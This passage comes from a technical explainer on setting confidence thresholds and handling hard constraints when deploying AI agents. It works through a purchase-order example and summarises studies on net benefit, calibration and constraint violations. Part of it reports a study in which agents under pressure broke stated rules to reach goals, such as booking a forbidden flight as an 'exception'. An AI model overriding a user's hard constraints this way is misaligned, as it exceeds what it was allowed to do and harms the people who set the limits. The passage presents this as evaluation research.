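Hoessly splits net benefit into the amount expected if the scores were calibrated and a correction for miscalibration. The average score of the 800 accepted orders is 0.9225, which gives an expected net benefit of 0.8 × (0.9225 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.49. Their true hit rate is 0.85, so the correction is 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.9225)/0.2 = −0.29. The actual net benefit is therefore 0.20, less than half of what a manager who trusted the scores would expect.

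The company can keep this scorer and raise the cut-off to 0.90, which restores the 0.300. Millard and colleagues suggest calculating net benefit at every possible cut-off for each t and plotting the highest value as an *upper envelope*. The gap between the envelope and the ordinary decision curve, here 0.100, is how much recalibrating the scores could gain. They warn that the corresponding method for cost curves, discussed below, is probably optimistic, because an operator may not be able to find the best cut-off in practice.

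Underconfidence can also make a model worse than no model. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) calculated net benefit for a disease that affects 20% of patients. They shifted one model's predictions up or down without changing how it ranked patients. At t = 0.05, net benefit is 0.158 for treating everyone, 0.160 for the calibrated model and 0.148 for a model that underestimates risk, so doctors would do better to treat everyone than to use the last model. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* calls a model "clinically harmful" if, at any threshold, its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is better.

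If the scores are calibrated at every value, a policy with its cut-off at t does at least as well on average as accepting everything or accepting nothing. Hoessly shows that a weaker condition is enough. The policy beats accepting nothing if the accepted outputs have a hit rate above t, and it beats accepting everything if the withheld outputs have a hit rate below t. With the overconfident scorer, the hit rate is 85% for accepted outputs and 40% for withheld ones, so the policy beats both alternatives even though its cut-off is in the wrong place.

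### Averaging over uncertain costs

Decision curves do not show which of two models is better overall if the curves cross and t varies or is uncertain. Several researchers have proposed averaging net benefit over the plausible values of t. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024), in *The continuous net benefit*, object that this assumes an accepted hit is worth the same at every threshold. Net benefit is measured in units of one accepted hit, so if a hit's worth changes with the threshold, the average mixes different units.

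The purchasing company's two scorers show how this can reverse a choice. Suppose half its orders have an exchange rate of 4 and half an exchange rate of 12. The scorers perform equally well on both kinds of order, and the company uses each scorer at its best cut-off. The average gains per order drafted are:

| | Current scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit at exchange rate 4 | 0.300 | 0.375 |
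| Net benefit at exchange rate 12 | 0.105 | 0.015 |
| Average gain if a hit always saves €10 and a miss costs €40 or €120 | €2.03 | €1.95 |
| Average gain if a miss always costs €120 and a hit saves €30 or €10 | €5.03 | €5.70 |

The exchange rates are identical in the last two rows, but the better scorer changes. The company therefore needs to know how much is at stake at each threshold, as well as how often each threshold occurs. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose a weighted average that gives more weight to thresholds with larger stakes. Here, the company would multiply each net benefit by the value of a hit before averaging, as in the last two rows. This requires the absolute values that decision curves were meant to avoid, as does any average across different stakes.

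*Cost curves*, which come from computer science, plot expected loss instead of gain. Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with one type, the *Brier curve*, which also sets the cut-off equal to t. It charges 2t for each accepted miss and 2(1 − t) for each rejected hit. In the example at t = 0.8, 6% of all orders are accepted misses and 22% are rejected hits, so the loss is 2 × (0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.22) = 0.184. Net benefit can be calculated directly from this:

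NB = a − loss / (2 · (1 − t)) = 0.76 − 0.184/0.4 = 0.300

At any single t, the model with the lower loss always has the higher net benefit, so a decision curve and a Brier curve rank the models the same way. The rankings can differ only when someone averages over thresholds, because a decision curve holds the value of a hit constant, while a Brier curve holds the sum of the two costs constant. Millard and colleagues conclude that neither assumption is right in general and that the costs should come from the case at hand.

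The area under the Brier curve is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes (1 or 0). Assel and colleagues argue against using it to choose medical tests. In one example, 20% of patients have a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to cure. One test detects 95% of cases and correctly clears 50% of healthy patients, while another detects 50% and clears 95%. The second test has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41. But at t = 0.05 the first test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the second has 0.098, which is less than the net benefit of treating everyone.

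Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, accept that averaging over every threshold from 0 to 1 includes many that no doctor would use, so they use a *bounded Brier score*, which averages the loss only over a plausible range. They tested it on four models that predict breast cancer risk, where guidelines recommend preventive treatment above a risk threshold between 1.66% and 3%. The model with the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) had the best bounded score within that range (0.000545, against 0.000662).

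The bounded score, however, averages loss rather than net benefit. Converting loss to net benefit means dividing by 1 − t, which barely changes for t between 1.66% and 3%, so the two averages should nearly agree over that range. For an agent with t between 0.8 and 0.95, the conversion factor 1/(1 − t) rises from 5 to 20. An operator who borrows the bounded score from medicine would therefore give the strictest thresholds much less weight than an average of net benefit would. Restricting the range removes the irrelevant thresholds, but the objection from Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues still applies to those that remain.

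### Net benefit from a limited test

Measured net benefit varies by chance, and it varies more when the exchange rate is high because each accepted miss counts several times. At t = 0.8, an accepted hit adds 1 to the total and an accepted miss subtracts 4. If the company tests the 0.85 cut-off on 1,000 orders, the standard error is about 0.038, and a 95% interval around 0.300 runs from 0.23 to 0.37. With 100 orders, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.53. The smaller test would probably show that the agent is worth using, but it could not show whether a cut-off of 0.85 is better than 0.70.

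Researchers disagree about what to do with such intervals. On a risk-neutral view, the operator should choose the policy with the highest estimated net benefit, and uncertainty is only a reason to collect more data. Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, describe a risk-averse alternative, in which it may be better to wait for stronger evidence because replacing an established practice can have costs that are hard to recover. They leave the choice to the user and calculate figures for both views, including the probability that a model beats both simple policies and the average net benefit lost by deciding without perfect information. The case for waiting seems strongest when an agent would replace a working process, and weaker for a trial the company can easily reverse.

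The right-hand end of the decision curve needs care because few outputs clear a high cut-off. Cruz and Korthauer tested a heart-attack model on 500 patients, 36 of whom had the event it predicted. They compared their Bayesian method with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data. As the cut-off t approached the highest predicted risk, the bootstrap interval shrank to zero width, as if the result were certain. The Bayesian interval stayed wide, but in that region it depends increasingly on the assumptions the analyst makes before seeing the data.

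### The same exchange rate in grading language models

The penalty in net benefit also appears in a proposal for grading language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, a model does best by always guessing. They propose adding a *confidence target* t to each question's instructions, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

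If a model's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

so answering pays only when q exceeds t. The total score divided by the number of questions is exactly net benefit. The version Moon tested is the same rule on another scale: multiply every score by 1 − t and add t. The penalties for targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 are 1, 3 and 9. (The paper gives 2 for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

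If the 1,000 purchase orders were graded like exam answers, with one point for each correct answer and no penalty for errors, answering all of them would score 760 and answering only the best 600 would score 540. With t = 0.8, each error would subtract four points, so the scores would be −200 and 300.

In an exam, however, t does not have to be based on the real consequences of errors. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary or even random targets, as long as the instructions state them. A company whose break-even probability is 0.95 therefore learns little from a model's score at t = 0.5.

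A stated target also has to change what the model does. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt to train for this failed. The training algorithm compared several answers to the same question and divided their rewards by the spread within the group. When a group contained only two different rewards, this division cancelled out the size of the penalty, so a wrong answer counted the same at a target of 0.9 as at 0.5. The paper removes the division. It also scales down the rewards at high targets, because the penalty grows without limit as the target t approaches 1 and can make training unstable. The scaling changes how much each target influences training, but not when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining at a given target. Decision curves and Brier curves differ by the same choice of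 units.

Their 4-billion-parameter model did decline more questions as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The share it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the target of 0.9. If these averages described a single set of questions, net benefit at that target would be 0.51 × (0.81 − 0.90)/0.10, or about −0.46, so the model would have scored better by declining everything.

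A 30-billion-parameter model came much closer, with accuracy falling short of the targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points when all questions were pooled. But on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, it fell short by an average of 36.8 points. An operator therefore needs to check the accepted hit rate on its own kind of task, even when a model meets its targets overall.

### Outputs without a yes-or-no decision

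Net benefit requires a clearly specified action, such as sending a purchase order, so it does not score free text, open dialogue or unconstrained tool use. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most emphasise accuracy and similar task-level measures, and assess less consistently how agents choose tools and recover from errors.

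With free text, using a single value for a miss treats very different mistakes as equal. Kalai and colleagues count a biography with one false statement the same as one with ten, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural. An operator can still define a hit as "no false statements" and decide whether to publish, but the net benefit is only as meaningful as that definition.

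In open-ended tool use, each action has its own costs and changes which choices come next. A customer-service agent, for example, might refund a purchase, replace the item or ask another question. The operator can calculate a break-even probability for a refund, because it is a single action with a known alternative. But the operator can't value the whole conversation by adding up the net benefits of separate actions, because a refund that looks worthwhile on its own may be a mistake if one more question would have solved the problem.

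## What if some errors are forbidden rather than merely costly?

Net benefit subtracts a finite penalty for each error, so enough correct outputs can offset it. The purchasing company may refuse that trade-off for orders that exceed the budget limit, just as a hospital would not accept a contraindicated prescription because the agent got many others right. An operator's options for handling such errors depend on whether software can detect them before anyone uses the output.

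### Constraints that code can check

Some breaches are visible in the output itself. If a purchase order states a total of €5,200 and the budget is €5,000, one line of code can stop it. Code can also catch a supplier who is not on the approved list, or a plan that relies on a tool the agent doesn't have. These constraints need a filter that rejects every output that fails the check, whatever its predicted hit probability. The operator doesn't have to choose a threshold, because the check gives a definite answer instead of an estimate.

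A filter also makes the remaining outputs more valuable. If code could detect all 47 violations in the example, groups 1 and 2 would shrink from 600 orders to 591. They would keep all 540 hits, but misses would fall from 60 to 51, raising net benefit from 0.300 to 0.336.

*SkillSelect-Serve* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads before a task. Many skills need tools, such as network access or a shell for running commands. For each of 88 test tasks, the system recommended a set of up to five skills from a registry of 35,353. The researchers then restricted the available tools and counted the sets with at least one skill that could not run.

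| Available tools | Contains a skill that cannot run, no filter | Same, with filter | Contains a relevant skill, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0% | 0% | 93.2% |
| No network | 44.3% | 0% | 87.5% |
| No shell | 58.0% | 0% | 79.5% |
| No code execution or network | 73.9% | 0% | 75.0% |
| Python sandbox with 3 tools | 80.7% | 0% | 72.7% |

The zeros follow from the procedure, which goes down a ranked list, skips any skill that needs a missing tool, and stops when it has five skills or runs out of candidates. The figures in the last column fall mostly because of the missing tools rather than the filter, since the extra relevant skills in an unfiltered list could not run.

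The system uses the same procedure to limit the length of the instructions. Without the limit, the top five skills fitted into a small agent's working memory for only 9.1% of tasks. With it, they always fitted, and one task out of 88 lost its only relevant skill.

The filter relies on a language model's labels for the tools each skill needs, so a skill with an incomplete label could still get through. The same model also labelled each skill's risk, and two people independently checked 120 of those labels. They judged six skills to be high-risk, all of which the model had rated as medium. A filter that blocked only skills labelled high-risk would have let those six through.

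### Constraints whose breach can only be predicted

Other breaches appear only after the order has gone out, such as when the supplier adds freight or customs duty that takes it over budget. In the example, a violation is an order whose final invoice exceeds the budget. Code can't find these in advance, but the company can estimate the probability *q* that an order will be a violation. In groups 1 to 5, *q* is 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20.

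Every group carries some risk, so the company can guarantee zero violations only by accepting nothing. If it wants to use the agent, it has to put a number on how much risk it will take. It has three options:

- **Cap the accepted violation rate.** Violations may make up at most a share α of accepted orders.
- **Cap violations over all outputs.** Accepted violations may make up at most a share β of all orders drafted, including those held back.
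- **Add a surcharge.** Each violation costs an extra amount k on top of the ordinary cost of a miss.

The same percentage can lead to different decisions under the two caps. With a cap of 1% on the accepted violation rate, the company can accept only group 1, which has three violations in 300 orders. A cap of 1% over all 1,000 orders allows ten violations, so the company can accept groups 1 and 2, which have nine in total.

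### A rule with two scores

The surcharge leads directly to a rule for single orders. With b the gain from an accepted hit and c the loss from an accepted miss, as before, the expected value of accepting an order is

p · b − (1 − p) · c − k · q

and the company should accept if this is at least zero. Solving for p gives

p ≥ (c + k · q) / (b + c)

When q is zero, this is the break-even probability from the previous section. Any risk of a violation raises the hit probability the order needs.

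Let b = 1, c = 4 and k = 20, where one unit is the €10 saved by a good order. Each percentage point of violation risk then raises the required hit probability by four points. The groups are worth:

| Group | p | q | Value before surcharge | Surcharge | Value after surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 225 | 60 | 165 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 75 | 120 | −45 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −100 | 200 | −300 |
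| 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −180 | 240 | −420 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −220 | 320 | −540 |

Group 2 used to be worth accepting and now loses 45 units. The best accepted fraction drops from 60% to 30%.

The company can make this decision with a cut-off on p alone, because in the example q falls as p rises, so orders with higher p are better on both counts. The cut-off only has to be higher than before, between 0.85 and 0.95. With these costs, it would still work if q rose with p, as long as q rose by less than a quarter of a percentage point for each percentage point of p.

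A second score helps when orders with the same p differ in q. Suppose all six violations in group 2 come from 60 orders whose suppliers bill freight separately. These 60 have a q of 0.10, the other 240 have a q of zero, and all 300 have a p of 0.85. With a cut-off on p alone, the company has to accept or reject the whole group. With both scores, it can accept only the 240 safe orders and gain 60 units, which raises its total from 165 to 225.

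### When a stricter threshold raises the violation rate

If q rises steeply with p, raising the threshold can increase the violation rate. Suppose the hits and misses in groups 1 and 2 are unchanged, but 12 of the 15 misses in group 1 and only three of the 45 in group 2 are violations. This could happen if group 1 consists of large repeat orders, because the agent rarely gets these wrong but a mistake is likely to exceed the budget.

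| Cut-off on p | Accepted orders | Misses | Violations | Miss rate | Accepted violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 600 | 60 | 15 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 15 | 12 | 5% | 4.0% |

Raising the cut-off halves the miss rate but increases the violation rate among accepted outputs from 2.5% to 4%. A manager with a 3% cap on that rate who raised the cut-off as a precaution would exceed the cap. The number of accepted violations still falls from 15 to 12, so a company that already meets a cap measured over all outputs can never exceed it by raising the cut-off.

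At k = 20, group 1 now loses 15 units and group 2 gains 15. The company should therefore accept the orders scored 0.85 and hold back those scored 0.95, which no cut-off on p can do.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) suggests how such a pattern could arise. The experiment used 1,000 test cases built from benchmarks for travel planning, web navigation and general tool use, plus a set of medical scenarios. In the high-pressure cases, the user's goal conflicted with a rule. In one, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent booked a flight as an "exception".

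The evaluation measured the share of applicable constraints that the agent satisfied at each step and, separately, whether it reached the goal. Reaching the goal counted as success even if the agent broke a rule, and so did a justified refusal when the task was impossible within the rules.

| Model | Constraints satisfied, low → high pressure | Goal success, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% → 54.5% | 60.9% → 69.0% |
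| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% → 39.7% | 48.1% → 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% → 46.8% | 66.3% → 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% → 32.8% | 12.2% → 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% → 32.2% | 13.1% → 9.2% |

All five models satisfied fewer constraints under pressure, while GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B reached their goals more often. If the purchasing company had trained its scorer on whether the chairs arrived on time and ignored the final invoice, the scorer could have given its highest scores to orders in which the agent overspent to meet the deadline. Counting a result as a hit only if it satisfies every hard constraint avoids this mistake, although q can still rise with p for other reasons, as with the large repeat orders.

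Jiang and Tang also tried having a verifier check each plan against the constraints before the agent acted. In preliminary tests, this improved results by only 3.2%. A filter that blocked every violation would have done far better, so the verifier presumably missed many violations or failed to stop the agent. Jiang and Tang measured violations but did not test an acceptance threshold, and they used models that developers have since replaced.

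Their constraint figures are also averages over individual constraints, so they understate how many outputs contain a violation. An agent that satisfies each of five constraints 95% of the time breaks at least one in 23% of its plans, if the failures are independent. TravelPlanner, the travel benchmark they adapted, has a stricter measure, under which a plan passes only if it meets all the user's hard constraints, such as the budget and room type. In a preliminary test on this benchmark, pass rates fell when tasks ran to more than 50 steps or when tools returned errors, and more so for hard constraints than for commonsense ones.

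### Good plans and permitted plans

A model's hit rate is also a poor guide to how often it breaks constraints. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 307 household tasks with hidden constraints. If the task was to remove wrinkles from a suit, for example, the house might have no iron, or the user might object to tools that produce a lot of heat. In the main test, each task had on average about 20 constraints of each type. After the agent proposed a plan, language models judged which constraints the plan broke, and a simulated user told the agent about them so that it could try again.

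A run succeeded if the final plan met every constraint and scored at least 4 out of 5 for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Subtracting the paper's success rates from its rates of permitted plans splits the runs into three outcomes:

| Model | Final plan breaks a constraint | Permitted but not good enough | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 21.8% | 67.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.8% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
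| GPT-5-Nano | 32.3% | 25.4% | 42.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.8% | 56.7% | 34.5% |

Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-Nano succeeded about equally often, but GPT-5-Nano's final plans broke constraints more than three times as often. With an extra penalty for violations, Gemini-3-Flash would be the better choice. Gemini-3.1-Pro broke the fewest constraints of the ten models but succeeded only about half as often as GPT-5.

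Efforts to improve either success or the share of permitted plans sometimes made the other worse. When Liu and colleagues told models which aspects of a failed plan were weak and let them revise it, success rose by around 10%, but the share of permitted plans fell by roughly 40% for two open models and 20% for two proprietary ones. Reminding models at every turn of the constraints already revealed typically raised the share of permitted plans by 5 to 15%, but raised success by less than 3% for three of the four models tested.

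In *AdaPlanBench*, the judges use the pass mark of 4 to decide whether a finished plan counts as a success. Nobody predicts success in advance or withholds plans with a low predicted chance, so the benchmark measures violations but does not test an acceptance threshold. It also compares different models, so it can't show whether q rises or falls with p among one model's outputs.

### What a cap implies about the price of a violation

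A company that caps violations also implicitly sets a surcharge on each one. With the original violation counts and a cap of five violations per 1,000 orders, group 1 uses three, and the other two leave room for 100 of the 300 orders in group 2. Accepting all of group 2 would gain 75 units and add six violations, or 12.5 units per violation. By keeping the cap at five, the company gives up 12.5 units for each additional violation it avoids. It would make the same choice with a surcharge of 12.5 units per violation, which would make group 2 worth exactly zero.

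In general, the company wants to accept the orders that maximise the sum of p · b − (1 − p) · c while keeping the sum of q at or below βN. Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for such problems, give the two-score rule again. The surcharge k is now the gain from allowing one more violation. It is zero if the cap makes no difference. A cap of ten makes no difference here, because the company would not accept group 3 even without it.

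A cap on the accepted violation rate leads to a slightly different rule:

p · b − (1 − p) · c − k · (q − α) ≥ 0

Any order whose violation risk is below α now earns a credit, because accepting it lowers the average. This can make it worthwhile to accept loss-making orders, and can increase the number of violations. With a cap of 1.2%, the company can accept group 1 and 75 orders from group 2. Suppose the agent also drafts 100 catalogue orders that can't exceed the budget but are right only 78% of the time. Accepting them loses 0.1 units per order on average, but lowers the violation rate enough to make room for another 150 orders from group 2, each worth 0.25 units. The company gains 27.5 units overall and still meets its cap, but the expected number of violations rises from 4.5 to 7.5.

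A cap over all outputs has a different loophole. If the agent drafts another 1,000 hopeless orders and the company rejects them all, a 1% cap allows 20 violations instead of ten. If harm depends on the number of violations, a fixed monthly limit or a surcharge is safer than either percentage cap. A cap on the violation rate among accepted outputs makes more sense when each recipient needs assurance about their own case, as a patient does with a prescription.

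Zheng and colleagues tried both a penalty and a cap on the risk of recommended skills. They converted the risk labels to numbers from 0 to 1 and added them up for each recommendation. With neither method, the average total was 1.475, and 94.3% of recommendations contained a relevant skill. The penalty cut the average to 0.588, and 93.2% of recommendations still contained a relevant skill. Capping each recommendation's total at 0.75 produced almost the same average, 0.584, but only 89.8% of recommendations contained a relevant skill.

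The surcharge probably did better because a cap on each recommendation can't allow more risk on one task in exchange for less on another. But the difference is only three tasks out of 88, and the recommendations under the cap also had to meet the length limit. The experiment varies the strength of both controls, but it adds up risk labels rather than counting harmful events.

### The trade between outcome and tolerated violation

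In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) put a threshold directly on the predicted probability of a violation. Their rule chooses the strategy with the best expected outcome among those whose probability of exceeding a budget is at most a stated tolerance. They tested it on medical treatment, aircraft engine maintenance and phone notifications, so the results apply to AI agents only by analogy.

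In a simulation of sepsis patients, the budget was 12 treatments per patient and the outcome was survival. Of 21 candidate strategies, 12 kept the average number of treatments within the budget. But five of those 12 exceeded the budget for more than 20% of patients, so a 20% tolerance ruled them out. Similarly, a purchase order whose expected invoice is below the budget may still have a high chance of exceeding it.

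The researchers then varied the tolerance while adding random errors of 15% to the predictions. They compared survival with that under the best strategy whose average cost stayed within the budget.

| Tolerated probability of exceeding the budget | Survival lost, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5% | 42.0 |
| 10% | 36.4 |
| 20% | 26.6 |
| 30% | 16.9 |
| 40% | 8.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 |

Between 10% and 30%, each extra percentage point of tolerance raises survival by about one percentage point. A hospital that chose 20% would therefore be acting as if preventing one budget overrun were worth roughly one life. This trade-off is approximate, because actual overruns were lower than the tolerance (12.6% at a tolerance of 20%). But it is hard to defend when the budget is a limit on the number of treatments, and a manager who looked only at the 20% tolerance would not notice it.

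The tolerance also treats small and large overruns alike. When their size matters, Kim and Jang suggest limiting the average cost in the worst cases instead. That rule was stricter in practice. In the sepsis simulation, a setting of 20% led to overruns of only about 2.4%.

Both kinds of limit depend on good predictions of the violation risk. When the predictions understated costs by 10%, the tolerance rule never chose a strategy whose true average cost exceeded the budget. It chose one 9.2% of the time when they understated costs by 40%, and 33.1% of the time at 50%. The predicted spread of costs must also be accurate. In a test based on intensive-care records, halving it raised actual overruns to 20.6%, just above the 20% tolerance.

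The purchasing company would struggle to estimate q accurately because violations are rare. At k = 20, group 2 is worth accepting only if its violation rate is below 1.25%. Six violations in 300 orders give a measured rate of 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the company can't tell whether the true rate is below 1.25%. If the true rate is 2%, the company would need to check roughly 1,300 orders from this group before the interval would typically exclude 1.25%. The decision is easier for group 1, which is worth accepting at any rate below 3.75%, because its whole interval, from about 0.2% to 2.9%, is below that threshold.

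## Where does the predicted hit probability come from, and how good is it?

To use any of the thresholds above, the purchasing company needs a predicted hit probability, p, for each order. It can get one from the language model that drafts the order, from a record of the agent's steps, or from a second system that checks the work. Some of these signals add almost nothing to the cost of a task, while others triple it. Most need converting before a score of 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance of a hit.

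### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. The simplest score multiplies them:

p = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Multiplying the token probabilities requires no extra model calls if the provider reveals them. But the product is the chance of producing the order's exact wording, which is different from the chance that the order is right. If every token has a probability of 0.98, an order of 20 tokens scores 0.67 and an order of 200 tokens scores 0.02, even if both are correct.

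In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this score on open models and found it too high on multiple-choice exam questions, where the answer is a single token, and too low on summaries and calls to other software, which take many tokens. Answer length probably explains part of that difference.

### Confidence that the model states

An operator can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This needs at most one more short call and works with any model. But in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, three agents rated their own answers, and the AUROC for spotting wrong answers was between 0.48 and 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

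Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models become more cautious when the penalty for errors is larger. They used the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, which deducts λ points for a wrong answer, with λ set at values up to 100. One wrong answer cancels λ correct ones, so answering is worthwhile only at a confidence of at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.99 when λ is 100.

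The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves to each model's stated confidence. The table shows results for five of the ten models on HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, which equals net benefit times 1 − t.

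| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score, model decides | Score, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) in the third column is the average gap between score and hit rate across bands of answers with similar scores, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

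The external threshold improved all ten models' scores, but they all stayed below zero, the score for always abstaining. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful estimates of their uncertainty but fail to act on them. On HLE, however, inaccurate estimates are a large part of the problem. Calibration errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so a model that followed its stated confidence exactly would still lose points. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

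### Agreement between repeated runs

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tested agreement between runs as a score. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total, using three tools (search, retrieve and finish). The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs.

The experiment measured agreement by how often the runs gave the same answer and how many different sequences of actions they took. It classed questions with at most two different sequences as "consistent" and those with four or more as "inconsistent". Accuracy was 82–87% on consistent questions and 41–65% on inconsistent ones. A separate test accepted an answer only if three runs all gave it.

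| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, consistent questions | 86.4% | 85.9% | 82.3% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy, inconsistent questions | 60.3% | 53.1% | 64.7% | 41.2% |
| Accuracy, single run | 81.5% | 79.6% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Accepted when three runs agree | 61.8% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 87.8% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 73.4% |
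| Net benefit at t = 0.8, accept everything | 0.075 | −0.020 | −0.320 | −0.390 |
| Net benefit at t = 0.8, accept if three agree | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.194 | −0.214 |

The last two rows apply the net benefit formula to the paper's figures and leave out the cost of the extra runs. Three runs cost about $0.03 to $0.15 per question, three times as much as one.

At t = 0.8, requiring three matching answers turned a loss into a gain for GPT-5 and Llama and tripled Claude's net benefit. The rule also cut Gemini's loss, but mainly because it accepted fewer answers. Those it accepted were hardly more accurate than answers from single runs. Yet Gemini had the largest accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent questions. Its runs apparently often reached the same wrong answer by different routes, so counting routes was more informative for Gemini than comparing answers. The company would have to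 test whether agreement in answers or in routes works better for its own agent.

Neither kind can reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. The agents gave consistent but wrong answers to between 5.5% and 10% of questions, and these accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. For the same reason, taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points.

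Agreement also partly reflects how hard a question is. Adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and close to zero for Claude. The accuracy figures depend on lenient grading, which accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. With exact matching, Claude's accuracy falls from 81.5% to 43.6%.

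The share of runs that give the same answer is a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is right, with calibration errors from 0.09 to 0.17. Agreement itself is also measured imprecisely when there are only a few runs. The paper's 95% bound on the gap between measured and true agreement is 0.43 for ten runs and 0.78 for three, which is too wide to narrow down the true agreement much.

There is little evidence on longer tasks. The experiment also covered 50 software tasks from SWE-bench, but it mainly measured how much the runs varied, with success rates for only ten tasks. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) cites another SWE-bench study in which runs agreed with each other but still failed without any visible sign.

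### Turning scores into probabilities

Recalibration converts a score s into a probability using outputs whose correctness is already known. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a and b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

*Isotonic regression* fits the best step function that never falls as s rises. It assumes no particular shape, but it gives every score on the same step the same probability, which creates ties.

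If a is positive, both maps are monotone, so apart from new ties they leave the ranking, the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged. They change only the hit probability that a cut-off represents. If 80% of orders with a raw score of 0.6 are hits, recalibration turns 0.6 into 0.8. The company can then set its cut-off at its break-even probability of 0.8, but it accepts the same orders as it would with a raw cut-off of 0.6.

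Recalibration can greatly reduce calibration error. On software calls by Qwen3-30B-A3B, Subramani and colleagues cut it from 0.26 to 0.025 with Platt scaling and to 0.021 with isotonic regression. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (2024) reports that 50 or 100 labelled examples were enough for recalibration when the scores were transformed first, and that this gave half the calibration error of plain Platt scaling.

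But recalibration can't fix a bad ranking. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* describes a model that needed to reach 75% accuracy on medical exam questions by answering only some of them. Its most confident answers were right 66.6% of the time. Temperature scaling, another monotone map, narrowed its stated confidence to a range from 0.38 to 0.62 but left that accuracy unchanged.

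The purchasing example shows both effects. Suppose the scorer gives group 3 a score of 0.85, although its true hit rate is still 0.70. A cut-off of 0.8 now accepts groups 1, 2 and 3, and net benefit at t = 0.8 falls from 0.300 to 0.200. A manager who trusted the scores would expect a net benefit of 0.350. The ECE is only 0.03, yet the company loses a third of its net benefit because the error moves group 3 above the cut-off.

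Raising the cut-off solved the problem for the overconfident scorer in the section on net benefit because that scorer still ranked the groups correctly. Here groups 2 and 3 share a score of 0.85. Of their 500 orders, 395 are hits, so recalibration lowers the score to 0.79, just below break-even, and the company accepts only group 1. Net benefit rises to 0.225, which recovers a quarter of the loss. To recover the rest, the company needs information that separates group 2 from group 3.

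### Classifiers on internal activations

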